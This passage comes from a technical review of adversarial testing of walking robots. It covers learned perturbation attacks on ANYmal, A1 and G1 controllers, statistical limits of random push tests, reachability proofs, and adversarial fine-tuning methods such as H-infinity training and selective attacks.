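The roll speeds are weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues take them to mean that the adversary causes more violent falls and more damage. But if this adversary trained on their usual reward, it was rewarded for making the base roll quickly, while the participants only had to make the robot fall. Nobody measured damage, since the robot was simulated.

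Shi and colleagues acknowledge that human performance is hard to evaluate formally and call the contest a first attempt. Still, it suggests that a competent roboticist attacking for five minutes will usually miss a weakness that brings the robot down in less than two seconds. With three successes in 100, the plausible success rate for similar people is between about 0.6% and 8.5%. A specialist with a week to practise, or someone who had watched the learned attack and tried to copy it, might do much better.

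The three winners also show that a person can topple this robot by hand, at human speed, with pushes and ordinary commands, even though the blind test policy's weakness is hard to find.

### Steering the robot to a worse place

Shi and colleagues ran their hardware attack on flat ground for safety. In simulation, they also had an adversary attack the perceptive field policy on stairs. The adversary received the same 208 terrain heights as the controller. It first turned the robot towards the edge of the stairs, then toppled it.

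The adversary loses a point for every control step that the robot survives, so it lost points during the turn. At the largest permitted turning command, a quarter turn takes just over three seconds, or about 157 steps. Shi and colleagues do not report how far the robot turned. But such a turn helps the adversary only if it makes the later fall quicker or more certain, so the adversary had evidently learned that using the stairs would make up for the delay.

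Miki and colleagues describe a weakness that an attacker could exploit by steering the robot, without falsifying its terrain data. When the robot faces a narrow drop, its sensors can't detect the ground beyond the edge and the controller treats the surface as continuous, so the robot may step off and fall. An attacker who could only influence the commands might do more harm by leading the robot to such a drop than by trying to unbalance it on a level floor.

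The evidence for this behaviour is one illustrated example on stairs and one on flat ground. Shi and colleagues give no success rates for the two settings, and they did not train an adversary without terrain data for comparison. Such an adversary might topple the robot on stairs just as often, because stairs are harder to walk on. Shi and colleagues also do not specify whether the channel experiment took place only on flat ground. If it did, its results may understate what commands alone can do.

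### A controller without a neural network

All the controllers attacked so far were neural networks, which are known to be vulnerable to small, carefully chosen changes to their input. To check whether this vulnerability causes the falls, Shi and colleagues applied their method to a different kind of controller on a simulated Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot.

This controller uses model predictive control. Engineers give it a simple model of the robot's physics and a goal. As the robot walks, the controller repeatedly uses the model to predict the near future and calculate which forces at the feet would best achieve the goal.

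Di Carlo, Wensing and colleagues (2018) developed the method for the four-legged Cheetah 3 in *Dynamic Locomotion in the MIT Cheetah 3 Through Convex Model-Predictive Control*. Their model treats the robot as a single rigid block without legs:

$$\ddot{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i f_i - g, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(I\omega) = \sum_i r_i \times f_i$$

Here $p$ is the position of the block's centre of mass, $m$ its mass and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. $I$ is the block's inertia, $\omega$ its angular velocity, $f_i$ the force of the ground on foot $i$, and $r_i$ the line from the centre of mass to that foot. The first equation describes how the foot forces hold the robot up and move it along. The second describes how a force applied off-centre turns it. Ignoring the legs is reasonable on Cheetah 3, where they make up about 10% of the mass.

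The controller then chooses the foot forces $u_i$ for the next $k$ time steps that minimise

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \lVert x_{i+1} - x^{\mathrm{ref}}_{i+1} \rVert_Q + \lVert u_i \rVert_R$$

The first term measures how far the predicted motion $x$ is from the desired motion $x^{\mathrm{ref}}$, which follows the operator's commands and keeps the trunk level. The second term penalizes large forces. The weights $Q$ and $R$ set the balance between the two terms. A foot in the air must exert no force, and a foot on the ground must not push sideways hard enough to slip.

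Di Carlo and colleagues' controller plans up to half a second ahead. The robot carries out only the first step of each plan, and the controller makes a new plan from the robot's latest position 20 to 30 times a second. With this controller, Cheetah 3 galloped at up to 3 m/s and climbed a debris-covered staircase without vision.

The version for the A1 comes from *Learning Agile Locomotion and Adaptive Behaviors via RL-augmented MPC* (Chen and Nguyen, 2023), which contributed a neural network that corrects the predictive controller's errors. Shi and colleagues describe their target as the predictive controller and don't mention such a network.

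The adversary altered commands and orientation, with the same limits and reward as against the perceptive field policy. It toppled the simulated A1.

An engineer can read this controller's equations, so it is easier to trace how the perturbations affect it. The controller bases every plan on the estimated tilt. If the estimate is wrong by 3 degrees, the controller tries to level a trunk that is already level. It also uses the estimated orientation to convert the planned forces into joint torques, so the real forces point 3 degrees away from the intended direction. About 5% of the force that should hold the robot up then pushes it sideways, which accelerates it at about 0.5 m/s² until the controller corrects the drift.

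The commands affect the robot partly by changing where its feet land. In the foot-placement rule that Chen and Nguyen give, one term shifts the landing point by 3 centimetres for every 1 m/s of difference between the actual and commanded speed. Reversing the command from 0.5 m/s in one direction to 0.5 m/s in the other therefore moves the next footstep by 3 centimetres, when a false tilt reading may already be pushing the robot off balance.

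The model's simplifications make the problem worse. Chen and Nguyen point out that it leaves out the momentum of the legs and any outside disturbance, and that it separates the planning of the standing feet's forces from that of the swinging feet's movement. The model also doesn't include false tilt readings, so the controller can't plan for them.

This experiment shows that such an attack can defeat a walking controller that is not a neural network. It can't show which kind of controller is more robust, because the A1 weighs about 12 kg and ANYmal about 50 kg, and the 3-degree limit comes from measurements of ANYmal's state estimator. Shi and colleagues also report no success rate or number of trials for the A1, and they tested only one freely available controller, which had not been tuned to resist attacks.

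### What made the robots fall

No single type of perturbation was necessary for the attacks to succeed. Commands and forces were enough without false sensor readings, and orientation errors and forces were enough without unusual commands. The hardware run used no outside forces. The A1 results also show that the cause of failure need not lie in a neural network.

After Shi and colleagues retrained the perceptive field policy, the same robot withstood the attacks, so weak legs or slow motors do not explain that policy's earlier falls either.

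The remaining explanation is the way the controller responded to a particular sequence of disturbances. Each perturbation was small enough to survive, but the next one arrived before the robot had fully recovered. The push tests support this, since pushes of the same size failed to make the robot fall when they did not depend on its motion. The evidence for the perceptive field policy is less direct. Shi and colleagues could have replayed a successful attack with its perturbations in a shuffled order, while keeping within the limit on how fast each perturbation may change. If the robot had stayed up, this would have shown that the order mattered.

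These results may not hold for other robots, because the hardware evidence comes from one controller on one type of robot, walking on a flat floor. It also comes from the university that developed the controller. Miki and Lee worked on both the controller and the attack, so the attackers knew the controller unusually well, even though their method did not use its weights. It might take larger or smaller errors to topple a robot with a lower trunk, wider feet or a better state estimator. Oh and colleagues made a different four-legged robot fail with learned pushes, but only in simulation.

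## What a successful or failed attack says about robustness

Every controller has a breaking point $D^*$, the smallest perturbation limit within which some sequence of perturbations makes the robot fail. If an attack succeeds under a limit $D$, then $D^* \le D$. A failed attack leaves open whether $D^*$ is above $D$, because a different reward or another training run might produce an adversary that succeeds. When Shi and colleagues compared rewards, the zero-sum adversary left the robot standing but the one trained with their own reward toppled it, so a tester who had tried only the zero-sum adversary would have called the controller safe.

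Milder damage, such as a loss of speed, also depends on the attack method. With the same limit on how much each reading could be changed, Zhang and colleagues slowed a simulated ANYmal by 24% with their STAR attack and by 20% with the next best method.

The breaking point is a limit on the size of pushes. A limit of 20 N also permits a push of 10 N, so raising the limit can never make the robot safer, although using a harder push sometimes can. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, applied repeated pushes to a simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot. Under one of its controllers, while slowing down at 0.2 m/s, Cassie withstood sideways pushes of 20 N but fell under 10 N. A tester who starts with a hard push and stops as soon as the robot survives could therefore miss a gentler push that topples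 it.

### A thousand trials without a fall

Random testing does provide evidence of safety, though of a limited kind. If each trial has a probability $p$ of ending in a fall, the chance of $N$ independent trials without one is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

For $N = 1{,}000$, the bound is 0.3%, the figure given earlier for the standard push tests. Shi and colleagues do not specify whether each of their four tests had 1,000 trials. If the 1,000 trials were split equally among the four tests, the bound for each would be 1.2%.

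Ruling out smaller failure rates takes many more trials. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and one in a million takes about three million. Weng and colleagues used the same formula with stricter settings and needed 9,206 safe runs in a row to claim a failure rate below 0.1% with 99.99% confidence.

The formula applies only to the distribution that the trials came from. In the standard tests, the force either stayed constant for at least two seconds or struck once. A force that reverses several times a second could not appear, so even a million trials without a failure would not have tested the robot against it. This is how a learned adversary could succeed every time under the same force limit. Even random pushes that reverse quickly would seldom form a dangerous sequence, because so many other sequences are possible.

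### Lowering the force until the robot stays up

Shi and colleagues propose using attacks to measure robustness. They trained one simulated controller without random pushes and another with them, then made a third by fine-tuning the second against attacks. Each controller had its own adversary, which trained under randomly varied force limits and received the current limit as an input, so it could learn different tactics for weak and strong pushes. For each type of terrain, Shi and colleagues then lowered the limit until the robot no longer fell, and recorded the smallest limit that still caused a fall.

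The robot fell at the smallest forces when its controller had been trained without random pushes. Training with random pushes raised the force needed to make it fall, and fine-tuning raised that threshold further, with a notable benefit on difficult, uneven ground. Shi and colleagues plot the thresholds but give only their ranking in the text. They call the experiment an initial exploration.

This order is plausible but could be wrong, because it compares only upper bounds on the breaking points. Two controllers with measured thresholds of 60 N and 80 N could have true breaking points of 50 N and 40 N, the reverse order, if the second controller's adversary trained badly. A controller that is harder for an adversary to learn from would also look more robust than it is.

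Shi and colleagues ran each adversary only against the controller it had trained against. An easy improvement would be to run every adversary against every controller and keep the lowest threshold for each controller. Training several adversaries per controller would also help.

*Keep on Going* (2025), a study of two-legged humanoids, reports the walking controller's reward at one, two, three and four times the original attack limit, rather than a single threshold. The resulting curve shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses, but a lower reward need not mean more falls. A weak adversary can also make the controller seem more robust than it is.

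### Rams, steel balls and artificial hills

Standard disturbance tests aim for repeatability instead of searching for the worst case. In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) used a machine from injury research that drives a 6.4 kg ram in a straight line with compressed air. The ram's peak speed is repeatable to within 0.1 m/s. They hit a real Digit, a two-legged robot, from the front 36 times as it walked in place under three different controllers. The best controller withstood a momentum of 26.4 kg·m/s, about that of an Olympic boxer's straight punch.

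Weng and colleagues measured momentum because the force of a blow depends partly on the robot. If the robot gives way, the contact lasts longer and the peak force falls. But a momentum threshold from a ram does not determine a force limit for an adversary, because the momentum a force delivers depends on how long it acts. A force of 100 N delivers 20 kg·m/s in 0.2 seconds and 500 kg·m/s in five seconds.

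Even with such a consistent machine, harder blows did not always have worse results. Under its manufacturer's controller, Digit fell after a hit at 3.89 m/s but recovered from one at 4.23 m/s. Another controller recovered at 3.214 m/s and fell at 3.216 m/s. Weng and colleagues do not explain these results. They let the blows land at any point in the stride because they consider it unfair to test a robot at one chosen moment. An adversary has no reason to avoid choosing the moment, and may learn to strike when the robot is most likely to fall.

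Four-legged robots may soon have a standard push test. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) follows a draft method from the standards organisation ASTM, in which a 500-gram steel ball swings from a fixed height into a Unitree Go2. The robot is standing still, so the test gives little evidence of how it would handle a push while trotting. The robot's posture also varies slightly, so the ball hits a different area each time.

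Tests of walking commands have a similar limitation. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) tests a two-legged Unitree G1 by drawing a random command and holding it constant for the rest of the run. This can measure how well the robot tracks speed, but it can't reveal a dangerous sequence of commands.

Terrain benchmarks test controllers on varied ground. In *Generating a Terrain-Robustness Benchmark for Legged Locomotion*, Zhang and Yang (2022) trained one neural network to produce realistic height maps from American elevation data, scaled down to patches about 5.6 metres wide. A second network learned where to place peaks and pits to make the patches difficult. They measured difficulty with a weighted score for edges, slopes and roughness rather than by counting falls, so the highest-scoring patch may not be the hardest for a particular robot. Researchers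 can compare controllers on the same patches, but the ground does not change in response to the robot.

### How aggressive should a test be?

In their 2022 paper, Weng and colleagues prove that all orders of testing the same cases find failures equally fast when averaged over every conceivable robot, because a case that is dangerous for one robot is harmless for another. A tester who knows nothing about the robot therefore gains nothing by starting with the cases that seem most dangerous. The paper's two Cassie controllers illustrate this, since they were weak against pushes from different directions.

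The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds because it assumes that every imaginable response to a push is equally likely, whereas real robots obey physics and tend to behave similarly in similar situations. It also doesn't apply when tests differ in how they react to the robot's state, as a learned adversary and a fixed push test do.

For tests that react, Weng and colleagues define aggressiveness through the starting states that a robot survives. Test A is more aggressive than test B if every state that is safe under A is also safe under B, and B has additional safe states. Passing A then implies passing B. A test with a higher failure rate is not necessarily more aggressive by this definition. In their driving simulations, a learned adversary caused the most crashes overall, but from one starting position it braked too early and the other car stopped safely. A simpler scripted test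 waited and caused a collision from the same position.

A learned adversary that topples a walking robot from its usual starting posture may still fail to find another posture from which an ordinary shove would topple it. This is a good reason to run the standard tests as well as the attacks.

### Why 50 newtons means different things on different robots

Thresholds are easiest to interpret when only the controller changes. A force of 50 N is about 10% of the weight of a 50 kg ANYmal but more than 40% of the weight of a 12 kg Unitree A1. Dividing the force by the robot's weight helps, but height, foot spacing and motor strength also affect how easily a robot tips over.

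Differences in sensors also make it hard to compare robustness between robots. A robot with a better state estimator than ANYmal's should face an orientation limit smaller than 3 degrees. But the two robots would then take different tests, and giving them the same limit would ignore the better sensors. Comparison is harder still when an attack uses several channels. If one controller tolerates 4 degrees and 10 N, and another tolerates 2 degrees and 20 N, ranking them requires deciding how many newtons are equivalent to one degree.

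Shi and colleagues concede that the variety of robots and sensors complicates direct comparisons. They add that a fair comparison of training methods would require showing that each controller is the best its method can produce on the robot tested. Otherwise, a low threshold may reflect poor tuning.

### What a proof would have to cover

A guarantee of robustness has to cover every perturbation sequence within the allowed limits, including those no adversary has tried. Engineers try to establish one by analyzing sets of states instead of individual runs. A robot's region of attraction is the set of states from which it returns to its steady gait. Reachability analysis computes which states can lead to a target or to a failure, and its robust form assumes the worst possible disturbance at every moment.

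The inverted pendulum from the first section shows how such a proof works. Suppose that the controller can instantly move the point of support $p$ by up to $d$ in either direction, and that a push accelerates the mass by $w$, up to a maximum of $W$:

$$\ddot{x} = \frac{g}{h}(x - p) + w, \qquad |p| \le d, \qquad |w| \le W$$

Now combine the lean and its speed into one number, $\xi = x + \dot{x}\sqrt{h/g}$. The controller can always stop $\xi$ from growing if

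$$|\xi| \le d - \frac{h}{g}\,W$$

If the height is half a metre and the support can move 10 centimetres either way, the safe region extends to 10 centimetres when nothing pushes the robot. For a 50 kg robot, pushes of up to 50 N shrink the region to 4.9 centimetres, and at 98 N it vanishes. Within the region, even the worst push cannot move $\xi$ past the edge, which proves that no sequence of pushes can topple the robot and makes it unnecessary to search through the sequences.

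This proof needs only two state variables, and it assumes an ideal controller. ANYmal's trunk and twelve joints have 36 positions and velocities in total. A grid with ten values for each would have $10^{36}$ points, even without counting the controller's internal memory. The velocities also change abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground, which complicates the mathematics.

Most results for walking robots concern very small models. *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (2026) certifies a set of states that a walker never leaves once inside, but the walker is a simple model that moves only in a vertical plane. The paper describes the demonstration as limited in scale.

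In *Gait Switching and Enhanced Stabilization of Walking Robots with Deep Learning-based Reachability*, Xia, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated walker with two links and four state variables. An older numerical method needed 12 hours to compute the region of attraction for one gait, while their neural network learned the regions for a family of gaits in 32 hours. They adjusted the network's estimate so that the walker recovered from 95% of the tested states inside the region, but they acknowledge that the estimate can't precisely guarantee safety. It also assumes that disturbances are temporary, such as a single shove that moves the walker to a new state, whereas a sequential attack keeps pushing during the recovery. Xia and colleagues leave lasting disturbances to later work.

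Compressing the state makes larger robots feasible to analyse. In *HALO*, Werner, Esteban and colleagues (2026) trained a network to summarise the state of a two-legged Unitree G1 at each footfall in 12 numbers, $z$. They then looked for a region where $V(z) = z^\top P z$, a quantity rather like energy, does not increase from one footfall to the next. When they simulated the full robot from 2,000 states drawn from this region, about 99.9% of the runs stayed stable, compared with about 76% for a cruder region.

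This estimate is accurate, but it is not a proof for the G1. Werner and colleagues located the edge of the region by random sampling, and they assume the full robot converges to the behaviour the 12 numbers describe. The simulations also varied only the starting state, so the 99.9% figure does not cover an adversary that intervenes at every step. *λ-Reachability* (2026) likewise learns to estimate safety for simulated and real humanoids, and it locates the boundary between safe and unsafe states better than earlier methods.

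*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) handles systems with up to 72 dimensions, twice as many as ANYmal's 36, so the number of dimensions is not always the obstacle. But its experiments involve manipulating objects and flying a quadrotor, not walking.

*ContractionPPO* (2026) makes the boldest claim for legged robots. It trains a walking controller together with a certificate of stability. The certificate concerns contraction, which means that any two motions of the robot converge exponentially, even if they start from different states. If contraction holds, a bounded disturbance can push the robot only a bounded distance off course, whatever the disturbance's timing, so the guarantee would extend to sequential attacks. *ContractionPPO* claims that contraction holds despite sensor noise, modelling errors and outside disturbances.

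Such a guarantee depends on the contraction condition holding in every state that an attack could reach, including states that rarely occur in training. A strong enough sequence of perturbations could push the robot out of the region where the condition holds. It would be useful to train an adversary against the certified controller with its perturbations limited to the guaranteed range, because a single fall would show that an assumption behind the proof was wrong.

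## Retraining the controller against attacks

Domain randomisation exposes a controller to many random pushes during training, but it does not prepare the controller for a well-chosen sequence of them. Shi and colleagues trained a controller with random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. An adversary with the same limit still defeated it, probably by applying forces in an order the controller had not met in training.

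Shi and colleagues argue that drawing each disturbance at random from a fixed distribution will hardly ever produce a dangerous sequence. For a rough estimate, suppose that a fall takes seven suitable pushes in a row, about as many as the adversary in the human contest needed, and that one random push in ten is suitable at each point. The whole sequence then has a one in ten million chance. A training run as long as Rudin and colleagues', with 34 days of simulated walking, would contain about 15 million random pushes, so the sequence would occur once or twice, which is too few times for a controller to learn much from it.

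The same gap appears on a two-legged robot, the Unitree G1. In the simulations in *Keep on Going*, the random disturbances and the learned adversary had the same perturbation types and limits. Controllers trained with random disturbances succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances and in none under the adversary.

Larger random disturbances are not an easy substitute for a learned opponent. In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) raised the largest random force on a simulated four-legged robot from the usual 30 N to 100 N, and training collapsed. Raising the limit gradually prevented the collapse, but the controller was still weaker than one trained against a learned opponent. Long and colleagues suggest that random forces are too hard for a controller early in training and too easy for one that has nearly finished.

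Wide randomisation can also make a controller overcautious. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) compares two ranges on TRON 1, a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg. The narrow range covers payloads up to 3 kg, and the wide one covers payloads up to 20 kg and almost frictionless floors. The wide range includes both extreme test conditions, but the paper describes it as conservative.

### Five per cent of training under attack

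Shi and colleagues' remedy is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished controller. They started from the perceptive field policy's existing weights and trained an adversary that could use commands, orientation errors and forces on the feet. They then continued the controller's training in simulation, with a 5% chance of meeting this adversary in place of the random disturbances. The controller's reward stayed the same. In effect, it now maximised

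$$J(\theta) = 0.95\,J_{\text{random}}(\theta) + 0.05\,J_{\text{attack}}(\theta)$$

where $J_{\text{random}}$ and $J_{\text{attack}}$ are its expected total rewards under random disturbances and under attack.

Even 5% of a 34-day run provides a lot of practice. An adversary that toppled the robot every 1.4 seconds would cause about 100,000 falls in that time, although the number would shrink as the controller improved.

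The share of training runs under attack is small because attacks cause so many falls that too many of them can make the controller overcautious. Suppose, for illustration, that walking more slowly lowers the controller's score by 1 point per run under random disturbances and raises it by 10 points per run under attack. With 5% of runs under attack, slowing down loses 0.95 points on average and gains 0.5, so the controller scores better at its normal speed. With 50%, slowing down loses 0.5 and gains 5, so the controller learns to walk slowly whether or not it is under attack.

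After fine-tuning, Shi and colleagues trained new adversaries against the improved controller, a step called a re-attack. The original controller had fallen with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees. The re-attacks failed at every error limit tested, from 0.1 to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the real ANYmal. The real robot kept its balance even when the operator also disturbed it by hand. Shi and colleagues chose 5 degrees as the upper limit because they judged larger errors unrealistic.

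This result is encouraging because the same method had defeated the original controller. But Shi and colleagues do not report how many adversaries they trained for the re-attacks, and a single adversary can easily fail for reasons unrelated to the controller's robustness. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that learned attacks are sensitive to their training settings. It used many more adversaries than earlier studies, which had used, for example, 30, 50 or 216. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026), which concerns robots that handle objects, found that the step size of one published attack was five times too small for the attack to reach full strength, so any defence tested against it would have looked better than it was.

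Fine-tuning seems to have cost the perceptive field policy very little in normal walking. Shi and colleagues compared it before and after on four types of terrain:

| Terrain | Change in average speed-tracking error (m/s) | Change in average joint torque (Nm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat ground | +0.002 | +0.42 |
| Stairs | +0.008 | +0.26 |
| Stones | +0.006 | −0.26 |
| Rough ground | −0.006 | −1.76 |

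The largest increase in tracking error, 0.008 m/s, is under 2% of a 0.5 m/s command. A controller that had become too cautious would lag behind its commands, so these figures are good evidence that this did not happen. But they are averages without any measure of spread, so they could hide occasional cases where the robot does not try to climb a difficult step.

When Shi and colleagues repeated the test on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the fine-tuned controller kept the robot on its feet, whereas the original controller had quickly lost its balance. No adversary chose these disturbances, so the training carried over to conditions outside the attack. However, people applied the disturbances by hand and may not have pushed equally hard each time. Shi and colleagues give no trial counts for this test or for their outdoor walks over slopes, sand, slippery ditches and steep mountain roads.

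### Patching one side leaves the other open

A controller can learn to resist one attack and remain weak against a very similar one. Shi and colleagues showed this with the simulated controller that was weak against pushes from either side. The first adversary had exploited only one of these weaknesses, and retraining against it left the other in place.

Fine-tuning the controller against that adversary made it more robust on the attacked side but left it vulnerable on the other. They then trained a second adversary, which found the remaining weakness, and fine-tuned the controller again. They measured the effect of each round by recording the smallest constant push that made the robot fall in each direction. After the second round, the controller was considerably more robust on both sides.

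The adversary that outdid the standard push tests could push towards only one side. After the controller was fine-tuned against it, a second adversary that could push towards either side succeeded, mostly by pushing towards the side that the first could not.

A four-legged robot's body is nearly symmetrical, but an ordinary neural network doesn't know that. It has to learn to resist a push from the left and a push from the right separately. Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025), in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, trained a two-legged robot called TopA with an extra penalty for asymmetrical behaviour:

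$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}} = \left\lVert S_a\big(\pi(o)\big) - \pi\big(S_o(o)\big) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $o$ is an observation, $\pi$ is the controller, and $S_o$ and $S_a$ swap left and right in observations and actions. The penalty is zero if the controller's response to a mirrored situation is the mirror image of its original response. With this penalty, training against pushes from the left should also help the controller withstand pushes from the right. All the controllers that Maslennikov and colleagues compared had the penalty, so their results do not show how much it contributed.

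Symmetry would not help with weaknesses that have no mirror image, such as a particular combination of a sharp turn, a tilt error and a tug on one foot. Shi and colleagues knew which two weaknesses to expect because they had created them, but the developers of a real controller don't know in advance which weaknesses it has.

The obvious response is to run more rounds. Maslennikov and colleagues adapted Shi and colleagues' method to TopA, with attacks on the commands, the gravity reading and the feet. They first trained the walking controller for 1,000 iterations. They then trained an adversary for 200 iterations with the controller frozen, followed by the controller for 200 iterations with the adversary frozen, and repeated this cycle five times.

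In simulation, the researchers added heavy random noise to the commands. The controller trained against attacks completed 73% of its 100 runs, compared with 12% of 100 for a controller trained without them. When the researchers pushed the robot with constant forces of up to 30 N for ten seconds, the average time before a fall rose from 8.48 to 9.71 seconds. Part of the gain may come from longer training, because the five cycles gave the controller another 1,000 iterations, and the paper does not specify whether the comparison controller received them too. The paper also reports no new attack after the fifth cycle, so the tests show better resistance to noise and steady pushes but not to a sixth adversary, which could attack in other ways.

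### An opponent that pays for its force

Another approach is to train the controller and its opponent together from the start, so that the opponent always attacks the current version of the controller. Long and colleagues did this in simulation with Unitree's four-legged Aliengo robot. Their opponent, called the disturber, is a neural network that receives the robot's state at every control step and outputs a force of up to 100 N.

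Training the controller and the adversary together is often unstable because making a robot fall is easier than keeping it upright. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) explains that the adversary can learn faster than the controller and destabilize training with overly aggressive disturbances. If a controller early in training falls immediately whatever it does, every action gets about the same score, so the scores don't show which actions are better.

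One way to keep training from collapsing is to limit the opponent's output. *HAFO* (2025) trains the upper and lower body of a humanoid as competing networks and restricts the upper body's movements. Long and colleagues capped the opponent's force and also penalized the opponent for using it.

The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that judges a controller by the worst ratio of error to disturbance. If the ratio stays below some number $\eta$, a small disturbance can cause only a small error. Long and colleagues define the error, or cost, at step $t$ as the task reward that the robot missed:

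$$C_t = R^{\text{task}}_{\max} - R^{\text{task}}_t$$

The task reward measures how well the robot follows its commands, and $R^{\text{task}}_{\max}$ is the most it can earn. If $F_t$ is the strength of the force, the disturber tries to maximise

$$C_t - \eta F_t$$

so each newton has a price of $\eta$. The controller maximises its usual reward, with the added requirement that its average cost stays below $\eta$ times the average force.

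Training adjusts $\eta$ after every batch of experience, according to the total cost and total force in that batch:

$$\eta \leftarrow 0.9\,\eta + 0.1\,\frac{\sum_t C_t}{\sum_t F_t}$$

Suppose a new controller loses 0.02 points of reward per newton. With $\eta$ at 0.02, the disturber's penalty for a 100 N push is 2 points. The Aliengo's task reward is at most 1.5 per step, so the push cannot gain the disturber enough in that step to offset the penalty. A 20 N push has a penalty of only 0.4 points and may be worthwhile. If the controller improves until it loses only 0.005 points per newton, the penalty for a 100 N push falls to 0.5 points, which favors harder pushes. If the controller then gets worse, the penalty rises again.

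This feedback probably explains much of the method's stability. The controller meets gentle pushes while it is weak and harder ones as it improves, without anyone setting a schedule. Because $\eta$ follows the recent average, the controller also has to keep reducing the reward it loses per newton.

Requiring low cost at every single step would be too strict, since a robot that has just been shoved needs time to recover. Long and colleagues therefore relax the requirement to

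$$\mathbb{E}\left[\eta F_t - C_t + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})\right] > 0$$

where $V(s)$ is the cost that the robot can expect to incur from state $s$ onwards. If the robot is moving towards a better state, $V$ falls and the controller gets credit for the recovery. Over a long walk, the changes in $V$ largely cancel, which leaves a limit on the average cost. Long and colleagues prove that a controller meeting a similar condition in every state has a guaranteed level of performance for a given amount of force. Training only encourages the condition on average, so the trained controller does not come with that guarantee. A limit on average cost also allows an occasional fall.

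Long and colleagues compared four controllers on simulated slopes, stairs and uneven blocks, with 32 runs per test. The first was trained with the full method, the second with the disturber but no cost limit, the third with the cost limit and random forces, and the baseline with only random forces.

Under random forces of up to 100 N, the controller trained with the full method tracked speed at least as well as the baseline, which had trained on the same forces. The controller trained with the disturber but without the cost limit failed immediately on every terrain. Another test applied sudden pushes of 150 N, 50% stronger than any in training, for half a second every four seconds. The controller trained with the full method recovered and followed its commands more accurately than the others, especially on stairs and blocks.

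The researchers froze each of the four controllers and trained a new adversary against it from scratch for 500 rounds. The controller trained with the full method withstood repeated attacks on all three terrains, while the other three failed the first time they were attacked. One of those three had been trained with random forces and the cost limit, so the learned adversary also contributed to the full method's result.

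A different kind of attacker would make the test more demanding. The fresh disturbers were trained by the same process as the one the controller had already faced. Although their stated goal includes future costs, the training rule scores each force by the cost at that step, so it gave little reward for setting up a fall several steps ahead. The disturbers also trained for a tenth as long as the controllers and could apply only forces, so the experiment did not cover false tilt readings or awkward commands. Long and colleagues report speed curves but not the proportion of runs that ended in a fall.

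They also trained a four-legged robot to walk on its hind legs under forces of up to 50 N. In 20-second simulated tests with a push of 100 to 150 N every five seconds, the robot fell far less often than one trained with random forces.

The hardware evidence is more limited, because Long and colleagues give no success rates for the real robots and did not run a learned attack on them. A real Aliengo climbed stairs and high platforms, crossed greasy surfaces and withstood kicks and pulls. A smaller Unitree A1 stayed standing on its hind legs when heavy objects hit it.

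### Attacking a humanoid only when it counts

An adversary can also be limited in how often it attacks. *Keep on Going* (AAAI 2026) is the published version of the humanoid study in which Zhang and colleagues trained a selective adversary against the Unitree G1. The study covers only a two-legged robot, which has less support than a four-legged one.

The adversary's penalty for each attacked step stands in for an attack budget, a strict cap on the number of such steps in a run, which would be awkward to train with. If $\lambda$ is the price of one attacked step, the adversary maximises

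$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \hat{R}_t\right] - \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{T} b_t$$

where $\hat{R}_t$ is its reward for making the robot unstable, and $b_t$ is 1 if it attacks at step $t$ and 0 if not. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, for example, an attacked step is worthwhile only if it adds more than 0.1 to the adversary's total reward. In training for whole-body movement, the controller's performance improved as the price rose from 0.001 to 0.1, then declined as the price rose to 10.

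Training starts with a trained walking controller and an adversary with random weights. The controller stays frozen for a number of iterations while the adversary learns to make it fall. Then the adversary stays frozen while the controller learns to withstand its attacks, and the cycle repeats.

In simulation, the study tested three types of controller for walking and whole-body movement:

| Controller's training | Success under random disturbances | Success under learned attack |
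| --- | --- | --- |
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Selective attacks | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The jump from 0% to 95.7% is hard to interpret because *Keep on Going* does not specify whether the final controller was tested against a newly trained adversary or the one used in its training. If it was the one used in training, the figure shows only that the controller had learned to withstand that adversary, and a new one might be more effective.

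The real-world trials avoid this problem because the difficulty came from the ground. In the earlier version of the study, Zhang and colleagues tested each controller 20 times on each type of terrain:

| Terrain | Trained with random disturbances | Trained with selective attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

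On stairs, successes rose from 9 to 17. If the two controllers were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance in about one in 50 experiments. For slopes, the figure is about one in 30. The gains on gravel, sand and grass could each be due to chance, but successes rose on all five terrains.

According to the study's abstract, the training improves the success rate by 40%, which is a relative gain. Averaged over the five terrains, the 20-trial success rate rises from 64% to 90%, an increase of 26 percentage points, or 41% of the starting rate. In the published version, it rises from 65.4% to 90.4%, an increase of 25 points, or 38% of the starting rate.

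The published figures contain an error somewhere. The paper describes five groups of ten trials on each terrain, so each success should add two percentage points and every rate should be even. Five of the ten rates are odd, including the 47% for the randomised controller on stairs. The slope in the photographs also changed from 30 degrees in the earlier version to 22 degrees in the published one, although the success rates are almost the same. The 20-trial figures do fit their description, and the improvement is large in both versions.

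On the real robot, the controller trained with selective attacks also completed a 120-second dance, while the one trained with random disturbances built up errors and lost its balance after 65 seconds.

### Timid robots and familiar opponents

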